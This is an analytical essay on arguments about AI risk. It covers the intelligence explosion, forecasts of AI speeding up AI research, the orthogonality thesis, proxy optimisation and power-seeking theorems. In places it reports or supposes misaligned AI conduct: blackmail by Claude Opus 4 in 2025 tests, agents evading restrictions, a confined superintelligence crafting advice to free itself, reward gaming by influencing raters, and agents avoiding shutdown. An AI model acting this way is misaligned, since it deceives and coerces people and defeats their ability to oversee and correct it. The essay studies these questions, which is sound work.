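Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's main argument doesn't need one, as the bottle factory shows. Samuel also conceded most of Wiener's point when he allowed for "subsidiary intentions," because a programmer who specifies a rule for deriving intentions doesn't necessarily know which intentions will result. All the theorems of arithmetic follow from a few axioms that people wrote down, yet they have been surprising mathematicians for centuries. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in the sense that the program and its data determine the output. Wiener's readers would have been reassured only if it also meant that the programmer could have foreseen the output, and in that sense it is false.

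Samuel's argument has also grown weaker as the technology has changed. He chose the features that his program considered, but the developers of a modern language model specify a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that no person chose individually. "Rules specified by the programmer" therefore no longer describes most of what determines the model's behaviour.

Wiener exaggerated in places too. He wrote that the draughts programs had escaped from the completely effective control of their makers. The programs were unpredictable, but anyone could have switched them off. He also said little about automatic safeguards, which can be as fast as the machines they guard. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too far. Such safeguards work well against foreseen dangers, but much less well against the unforeseen strategies that worried Wiener.

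Samuel (1962) held to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In a letter and draft review, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He preferred what Wiener had written in 1952, that the danger lay in human stupidity and that machines would always be far simpler than brains. Yet Samuel admitted in the same document that computers had developed far beyond what Wiener expected in 1952 and would soon handle many tasks once thought to belong to people. Twenty years without a disaster were fair evidence about the computers of those years, but weak evidence about much more capable ones.

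Wiener had the better argument on the main question. The break-in at Hugging Face fits both positions. People had set the system's goal, as Samuel would have insisted, but like the patient with ataxia, they did not know in time that they should act.

### Good's intelligence explosion

None of this required a machine to be more intelligent than a person. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, considered what would happen if one were. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, which Pablo Stafforini quotes on his website, Good predicted that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He said it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

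Good (1966) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that other writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so if people can build an ultraintelligent machine, it can build a better one, because it is a better designer than they are. The new machine can do the same, and human intelligence is soon left far behind.

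The first step is sound, provided that a better machine is physically possible. But Good's premises do not support his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because they leave open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to build. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines could improve forever without passing a fixed limit.

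Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People can trust a docile machine's advice, but they already have most of the control they are asking about. A machine that isn't docile may give advice designed to mislead them. Asking the machine therefore helps only if people have some other way to establish that it is docile, or can check its advice without relying on its honesty.

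His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this does not refute the argument, which contains no date.

### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He thought Good had described the runaway process correctly but had not faced its consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He forecast the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, computer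 networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

His argument for rapid change starts from evolution. Natural selection tests a design only by whether animals live or die. People can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would bring about another change of the same size. The comparison is suggestive, but a mental trial is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it, and people often have to test their ideas in the world before trusting them.

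Forecasts of human affairs depend on some understanding of the people whose decisions shape them. Vinge's most influential claim is that once more intelligent minds are making those decisions, people will have to discard their models of the world. He called this point the singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for a similar limit, though he seems to have meant ordinary technological progress. Science fiction writers had noticed the problem early, when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully and met "an opaque wall across the future".

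Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster. If it ran a million times faster, one day for people would be more than 2,700 years for the machine. He used this example to argue against Eric Drexler, an engineer who had proposed confining superintelligent machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge wrote that a confined mind with that much time to think could devise helpful-sounding advice that would also set it free. He thought strict built-in rules would fail too, because they would make the machine less capable and competition would favour machines without them.

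"Strong superhumanity" would differ from human intelligence in quality as well as speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If not, people might be unable to understand a strongly superhuman mind however long they studied it.

The comparison with animals may overstate how little people could understand. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a 1998 email exchange in which Vinge took part, Hal Finney called it "an attractive analogy" while asking whether people could understand posthuman minds. Unlike dogs, people can read an explanation, check a proof and work out what is physically impossible. Vinge himself made predictions about the period after the singularity, including that human-level automation would still be useful. It is easier to defend the narrower claim, familiar from Deep Blue, that people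 could not foresee a superintelligence's particular actions and could foresee results only as far as they knew its aims and limits. Researchers began to prove formal versions of such claims much later.

Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. A single neuron might do far more computing than most researchers believed, and the hardware of the time could then have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Chips would improve until their designs became too complex for engineers to automate, and progress would level off. Good's argument does not account for this kind of obstacle.

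### A model of the explosion

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is the ability of the AI systems that do the research, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. The constant c covers everything else that affects this rate, such as computing power. The exponent k measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Doubling I multiplies the growth rate by 2^k, which is about 1.4 when k is 0.5, 2 when k is 1, and 4 when k is 2.

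The table shows the results when c = 1 and I starts at 1. The units of time are arbitrary.

| k | Time taken by each of the first three doublings | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83, then 1.17, then 1.66 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.69 each | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 0.50, then 0.25, then 0.125 | no value, because I diverges at t = 1 |

When k is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so the machines keep improving themselves without an explosion. When k is 1, the doublings come at regular intervals. When k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into one unit of time. In a physical system, growth would continue only until it reached some limit that the equation leaves out.

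Good assumed that machines can improve machines, which could be true for any of these values of k. People who expect an explosion think k is at least 1. Sceptics reply that the easiest improvements come first, so each further gain requires more ability than the last, which lowers k.

Early data would hardly show which curve applies. At t = 0.3, the three values of I are 1.32, 1.35 and 1.43, and noise in any real measurement would hide the difference. By the time the curves had clearly separated, the k = 2 curve would be close to the point where it goes to infinity.

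The model also treats c as constant, although a real laboratory depends on things that greater intelligence does not immediately supply. Suppose experiments take up half of a research project's time, and AI reduces the other half to nothing. The project then takes half as long, and greater intelligence can shorten it further only if the AI finds a way to use fewer or faster experiments. In AI research, the experiments are mostly training runs, so computing power is the most likely bottleneck. In medicine, the bottleneck might be the years a clinical trial takes.

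### Can intelligence be a single number?

The equation represents intelligence by a single quantity, I. In 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker objected to this way of thinking in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. As Alexander quotes him, Pinker holds that warnings about superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people to an omniscient machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. It is also limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

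Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if intelligence is hard to define, and that his argument needs only for this progress to continue past the human level. He pointed out that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that each time the models later did things Pinker had thought unlikely.

He also cited statistical evidence that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and other animals, and Alexander wrote that a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He expected AI systems to pass people eventually even at the tasks they are worst at. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a person because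 size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

Alexander's argument that the word is usable is the stronger one. But his statistics describe differences among existing systems, and most of the newer ones had more computing power and more data of every kind, which would tend to raise all their scores together. The pattern may not hold far above human ability. Still, an intelligence explosion requires only systems that are good enough at the particular tasks involved in AI research, not perfectly general ability.

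A more technical point in Pinker's favor is that the value of k depends on the scale chosen for I. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into an index on which steady progress looks like a straight line. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Steady progress on this scale looks exponential. The two measures therefore give different estimates of k for the same models.

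The other half of Pinker's objection, about the need for observation, is harder to dismiss. GPT-6's advantage over GPT-3 doesn't answer it. No amount of thought will reveal the side effects of a new drug if nobody has the relevant data. But a superintelligence need not be omniscient to be dangerous, and the need for observation limits some fields more than others. Mathematics requires no observation of the outside world, and AI research can generate its own data by running experiments in a data centre. For self-improvement, then, the question is mostly how much a shortage of computing power would slow the process.

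### Is AI speeding up AI research?

By autumn 2026, several measurements were relevant to that question, and most of them depended on one company. In September, Anthropic reported on an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

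A larger share of the work does not necessarily mean faster progress. In its models' system cards, Anthropic had not reported a sustained doubling of its pace. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

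The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's main calculation, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how much the result changes with the method.

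| Measure | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Pace in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times the earlier pace | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Employees' own productivity with the newest internal model | About 12 times | Self-reported by employees in informal polls |
| Pace on Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Calculated by METR from Anthropic's data |
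| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR |
| Pace when other companies' models are included | 1.4 times | METR |

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. This answers a doubt Benjamin Todd raised earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he suggested that the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in computing power. He also thought that researchers' productivity gains were probably too small to speed up progress much.

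Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a poor explanation for the further increase that began in late 2025. Companies introduced them in 2024, well within METR's baseline period. They seem to be responsible for an earlier acceleration, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which found faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures of AI ability.

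METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more at first. This estimate is much less certain than the finding about computing power. It also depends on evidence that the public cannot examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and he promised a separate report from Anthropic.

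As thezvi points out, anyone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That argument fails once the unreleased internal models are included, so outsiders could not have detected the acceleration on their own.

The employees' figure of 12 times need not contradict METR's figure of about two. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's. Bottlenecks would also produce such a gap. If AI made half of a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only 1.85 times faster. This is an illustration, not METR's explanation.

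METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's researchers changed their minds several times and were not confident in this conclusion. They also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before the acceleration, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

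None of this is yet full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and people still directed the work. METR, however, saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and, by its own account, is making strong progress towards this.

In its risk report of February 2026, which METR (2026) reviewed in May, Anthropic argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. But in November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR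 but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That month, in remarks reported by thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if companies did not slow down. He was impressed that the pace had roughly doubled even though diminishing returns and limited computing power were already holding it back.

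The "if" in Cotra's sentence matters because a single comparison between two periods cannot distinguish a one-off boost from compounding gains. AI assistants could have doubled the pace by raising c in the equation once, as a better programming language might. Or every gain in ability could be adding to the speed of the next, as Good expected. If the gains compound, later assessments should find the pace well above twice the old one and still rising as the models improve. If the boost was one-off, the pace should stay near twice the old one.

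## Why intelligence does not ensure acceptable goals: the argument from 2000 onward

Good and Vinge mostly discussed how capable machines might become, and left open what goals such machines would pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that question after 2000. That year he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small American research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, because he expected such an intelligent mind to work out what was right. Within a few years he considered that expectation a serious mistake. The argument that intelligence does not ensure acceptable goals then took most of its present form in two academic papers, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom expanded the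 argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Theorems now support two parts of the argument, and a few experiments are relevant to it. The rest is philosophical reasoning about a kind of system that nobody has built.

### Four premises

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else.

1. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system does not acquire good goals just by becoming more intelligent.
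2. Difficulty of specification: nobody can yet state everything people value and make a system pursue it, so the system's real goal will probably leave out something important.
3. Instrumental convergence: many different final goals give reasons for the same means, such as gathering resources and staying in operation.
4. Decisive capability: a superintelligence could get what it pursues even if people tried to stop it.

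If all four hold, a superintelligence could pursue something people never wanted, gather the means to achieve it and succeed over their objections.

The argument needs every one of its premises. If orthogonality were false because great intelligence always brought good goals, a badly specified goal would not matter, since the system would correct it. If people could specify what they value and make a system pursue it, instrumental convergence would help them, because the system would gather resources to serve good ends. People would still have to agree on whose values to specify. If instrumental convergence failed, a system with an odd goal, such as counting grains of sand, might do only local damage. And if no system could overcome human opposition, people could correct bad goals once they noticed them, as they correct faults in other technology.

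However, restoring a guarantee would require showing that a premise is false, not just raising doubts about it. Anyone who claims that disaster is likely must show that the four premises are probably all true.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) does make the stronger claim. It argues that AI will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and to pursue the wrong goals, which would be lethally dangerous. It concludes that if researchers build one with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", though a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. The four premises assume goal-oriented behaviour. They apply to agents, and a system that only answered questions might have no goal to protect.

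### Would a wiser mind choose better goals?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so a superintelligence's only final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

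People find the idea strange partly because every highly intelligent being they have met is human. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though an alien would be attracted to human women. An AI could be even less like humans than that alien, which would have evolved and would presumably care about finding food and avoiding injury.

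Bostrom answers the usual objection, that a mind able to master physics would also discover moral truth and act on it, without denying that there are moral truths. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could know every moral fact and have no desire to act on it. If he was wrong, the machine might still have another desire strong enough to override what it knew, or it might be a brilliant planner that lacked whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. His indifference to Tuesday pains may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely clever at arranging for his pains to fall on that day.

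*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary on Bostrom's book, observes that his answer to critics relies on the possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelming. He claims only that a superintelligence could have such goals. That is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees acceptable goals, but it does not indicate how common such minds would be.

The skill Bostrom calls intelligence would make a machine powerful whatever we called it, so his argument does not rest merely on leaving moral insight out of the definition. A confidence trickster understands very well how his victims will feel, and uses that understanding to rob them. Anyone who wants moral truth to guarantee acceptable goals has to show that it exists, that every capable planner would find it, and that finding it would displace the planner's existing goals. Philosophers still disagree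 about whether it exists. People might also dislike what it required. If it required maximising total happiness, a machine might conclude that the resources people use could support a larger number of happier beings.

The orthogonality thesis therefore still holds, but it covers only which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will produce. That depends on how well they can specify a goal.

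### A score that omits something

Yudkowsky argued that human values are too numerous and too entangled for anyone to write down, and that a goal that left out even one might lose most of what made the others worth having. The robots in the story "With Folded Hands" pursue such a goal. A small calculation shows how this loss can happen without malice or misunderstanding.

Suppose a city has ten units of money to divide between roads and hospitals. If it spends *a* on roads and *b* on hospitals, the value to its people is ln *a* + ln *b*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by 0.69 whenever a quantity doubles and falls by 0.69 whenever it halves, so a unit of money matters more to a service that has less. The city lets a system divide the money but scores it only on roads, ln *a*.

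| Roads (*a*) | Hospitals (*b*) | System's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

If the city begins with too few roads, the score and the value to people rise together as *a* goes from 2 to 5, and anyone who checked during this period would conclude that the system was working well. The value to people is highest at an even split, where *a* is 5. Beyond that point, the system can still raise its score from 1.61 to 2.30, but the value to people falls from 3.22 to −4.61.

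Most of the damage comes from the last small gains in the score. Moving from 9.99 to 9.999 adds less than 0.001 to the score and takes 2.30 away from people. A mediocre optimiser might never pursue so small a gain, so in this example the more capable system does more harm, even though both have the same goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, and a system that optimises a proxy objective covering only some of them. Under certain conditions, optimising any such proxy for long enough pushes human utility below any level one cares to name. The conditions are these:

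- People always prefer more of each attribute, and resources are limited, so that at some point more of one means less of another.
- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute and never changes.
- The system keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or rises without limit if there is no highest value.
- An attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough to do the damage.
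- Any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, the possible states with at least a given utility form a closed and bounded set, whatever utility one picks.)

The city meets these conditions if we take the attributes to be ln *a* and ln *b*, since ln *b* falls without limit as hospital spending approaches zero.

The size of the loss depends on the theorem's conditions. If people valued *a* + *b*, every division of the ten units would be worth 10, and neglecting hospitals would cause no loss. If they valued ln(1 + *a*) + ln(1 + *b*), an even split would be worth 3.58 and having no hospitals 2.40, a limited loss. The theorem's unlimited loss requires something that people can't do without, however much they get of everything else. Food and breathable air meet that condition, but many other things people value don't.

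Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends content. In their example, people care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the designers include only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same happens with any other pair, so choosing the pair more carefully does not help in the long run.

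They found two remedies within the model. The first is a system that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it is difficult to make a system avoid changing things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy. For example, the city could reward road-building until *a* reached 5 and then stop. As long as the system wastes nothing, people can guarantee an improvement at each step by choosing the attributes that matter most to them then. But the system must change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, which did not happen in the case of Wiener's factory owner, who noticed his mistake six months too late. The system must also not interfere with people's ability to change its objective. A superintelligence beyond human control would meet neither condition.

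Another approach is to optimise less hard, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for doing so. A system that stopped at *a* = 8 would leave the city with a tolerable 2.77. But its owner would have to accept a lower score than competitors got, and would need a way to know where to stop.

### Do language models already know what people value?

Most of this argument is older than the technology behind current chatbots. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, full of praise, blame and advice, rather than being given a list of values. It can easily explain why a city should not close its hospitals to build roads. Language models may therefore seem to have solved the specification problem by accident.

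This point has some merit. In 2012 Bostrom wrote that an AI with a simple goal such as calculating pi would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That now looks doubtful, since nobody knows how to train a general-purpose system whose only goal is to calculate pi. In the same paper he noted that a machine might inherit human motives if it were a detailed copy of a particular person's brain, but he warned that the copying could corrupt the person's values. A language model is a much looser copy, because it learns what people write, which doesn't always match how they live.

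A system can also know what people value without pursuing it. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail, although models of that kind can explain why blackmail is wrong. The small models that Tice and colleagues trained on ordinary web text in 2026 also often chose misaligned answers before any post-training, so human text alone did not give them acceptable goals.

However, a modest amount of extra training on good examples removed most of the bad behaviour in both experiments. If human values were too intricate to convey, so little training should not have helped so much. It is less clear how far the improvement extends, because OpenAI's larger test found no consistent difference in realistic conversations and tasks. All these tests also depend on people recognising bad behaviour, which would be harder if the system were opaque.

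The problem of proxies also arises in post-training. Companies often train a model to produce answers that human raters approve of, and because human ratings are slow and expensive, they train a second model (a reward model) to predict them. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as training optimises the predicted rating more and more strongly. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises their results, the predicted rating keeps rising while true performance peaks and then declines, much as in the city. The study measured "true performance" with another model in place of people, so the result is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its size in commercial systems. *The Veto Variable* also infers, as Gao and his colleagues did not, that because people set and enforce the score, a capable system's easiest way to get a high one might be to influence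 those people.

Language models have weakened the claim that nobody can convey human values to a machine. They provide much less evidence that a machine will act on those values in situations its training didn't cover, or when the action that scores highest doesn't produce a good result.

### Why unrelated goals might lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Bostrom preferred to avoid the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that few people feel an urge to fill in a tax return, but most do it because not doing it would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

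Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve most goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists and still has that goal, so it has reasons to preserve both itself and the goal. The other three are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The agent need not value any of the five for its own sake.

An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom considers an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

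He also gives exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. People who decide to have a child often expect their values to change. Extra intelligence can also take more resources than its benefits justify. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

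In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected this line of thought. They argued that people and other animals want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured those that did. They reasoned that a machine has no such history, so it will not have these desires unless somebody puts them in, however intelligent it becomes.

LeCun and Zador are right about innate drives. A chess engine, for example, does nothing to resist being switched off. But Bostrom had already agreed that an artificial agent might place no value on its own survival. He argues that it would still have a reason to keep running so that it could pursue its other goals, provided it can represent its own shutdown as something that would prevent this, which a chess engine can't do. Language models also fit LeCun and Zador's picture less well than the systems of 2019 did, because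 they learn from text written by people with the evolved desires that machines are said to lack.

LeCun's better argument is that engineers would build in safeguards. Omohundro's definition allows for this with the words "unless explicitly counteracted". The dispute is then over how hard it would be to build safeguards that work. People would have to specify the safeguards too, and a capable system might satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose. As a later section describes, some agents got around restrictions in 2026 to complete a task, although nobody had given them a desire to dominate anyone.

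### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states of the world by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, a policy specifies the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy gets the agent as much reward as possible.

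Suppose the agent has to choose between letting people shut it down, which leads to one permanent outcome, and staying on, which gives access to nine others. If the ten outcomes have random rewards and only the final outcome counts, staying on is better in nine cases out of ten. None of these reward functions assigns value to survival itself. Staying on is usually better only because it gives access to more outcomes.

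Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the reward that an optimal agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent with only one possible outcome can expect 0.5, and an agent that can choose among nine can expect 0.9.

The proof does not depend on the rewards being random. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other outcomes gives a reward function that makes staying on best. So among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. The theorem extends this result to many larger environments, for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal for such an agent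 to avoid being killed by the ghosts, although most of these functions do not resemble the game's scoring system.

This argument answers the objection that only someone who thinks of machines as human would expect them to avoid shutdown. But it doesn't settle how a trained system will behave, for several reasons.

The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. They could deliberately give a high reward for shutting down on request. Few of the rearrangements do this, but that doesn't make such a reward function hard to choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that this may be difficult. That difficulty is the specification problem, which the theorem doesn't address.

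Trained systems are rarely optimal, and they seldom have the complete view of their surroundings assumed in the model. They also do not necessarily pursue the reward that developers used to train them. The reward determines how a system's internal numbers change during training, but people have to study the finished system to find out what it pursues, if it consistently pursues anything.

Even optimal agents do not always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which the choice that gives an agent more power is a detour for most goals and is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. They say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others, and they warn that their results do not prove a superintelligence would seek power.

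Turner and Tadepalli partly removed the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They found similar power-seeking tendencies in many kinds of decision-making besides perfect optimisation, provided that someone can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing a setting such as its reward function. Their result still describes a tendency across the possible settings, whereas a company will deploy a system with one particular setting.

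### How strong is the convergence?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that certain means would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that agents with those goals will probably pursue those means. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts this distinction. The first claim can be true without the second, because a useful means may have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits or may interfere with something better. For example, money would help almost anyone achieve almost anything, but few people rob banks.

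Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the second claim on an imaginary agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires (as Bostrom predicted), and towards choices that offer more options later. He found no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and thought his results gave at best weak support to the expectation of catastrophe. In an online discussion, Gallow explained that two of these biases can conflict, because keeping options open leaves more to chance, and that he did not know which bias would be stronger in a given case.

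Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that looking for a bias towards particular plans misses what those plans have in common. Even if random desires make any two complete plans equally likely to be the best one, nearly all the best plans may share a first step, just as most journeys begin with leaving the house. Whether they do depends on the environment, as the theorem of Turner and colleagues also suggests. Random desires are also a poor model of a trained system, which weakens Gallow's positive and negative findings equally.

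*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal, so it cannot be failing to take the means to a goal it has. This seems correct as a point about irrationality. But a system that chose actions by their expected effect on its present goal would still, before the change, rank changing that goal as a bad option, whether or not the change counts as irrational.

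The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that the case for an existential threat needs a strong version of the thesis, in which agents not only have some reason to acquire power but seek it to a degree that disempowers humanity. He finds that none of the leading defences establishes this. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he had already argued that the theorems don't establish it either.

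This criticism succeeds against anyone who thinks catastrophe follows from the thesis alone. It does not refute the weaker conclusion, because failing to prove that agents will seek power does not prove that they won't. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that the claim may have little predictive value, since we often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. The claim predicts more, however, about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

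### Capability changes the incentives

Most people who don't rob banks have moral objections, but somebody without any would still have to consider guards, police and prison. An agent that could ignore all of those would need some other reason not to take the money.

Bostrom's account has the same structure. He expects unlimited acquisition of resources mainly from a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and so is free to shape the future as it likes. He concedes that strategy among agents of similar power is complicated and that nobody fully understands it. An agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might behave well for as long as cooperation was the best way to get them. Bostrom writes that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" if it ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

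If that is right, good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence about how the same system would behave with much more power. The argument is also hard to test, because we should expect a weak system to behave well whether its goals are good or bad. If every well-behaved model were treated as a concealed threat, no evidence could count against the argument. Researchers can learn more from situations in which systems with good and bad goals would behave differently, for instance by giving a system what seems to be an unobserved opportunity to break the rules.

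The claim that any system could become decisively capable has had less formal study than the claims about goals. MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that connecting more chips is sometimes enough to give an AI more computing power, whereas birth limits the size of the human brain. These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence stops at the human level, but weaker reasons to think that one system could prevail against everyone else. Fast thinking does not by itself provide factories, allies or electricity, and other AI systems might oppose that system. People might also gain some advantage by predicting its behaviour, inspecting it before running it and keeping the power to halt it.

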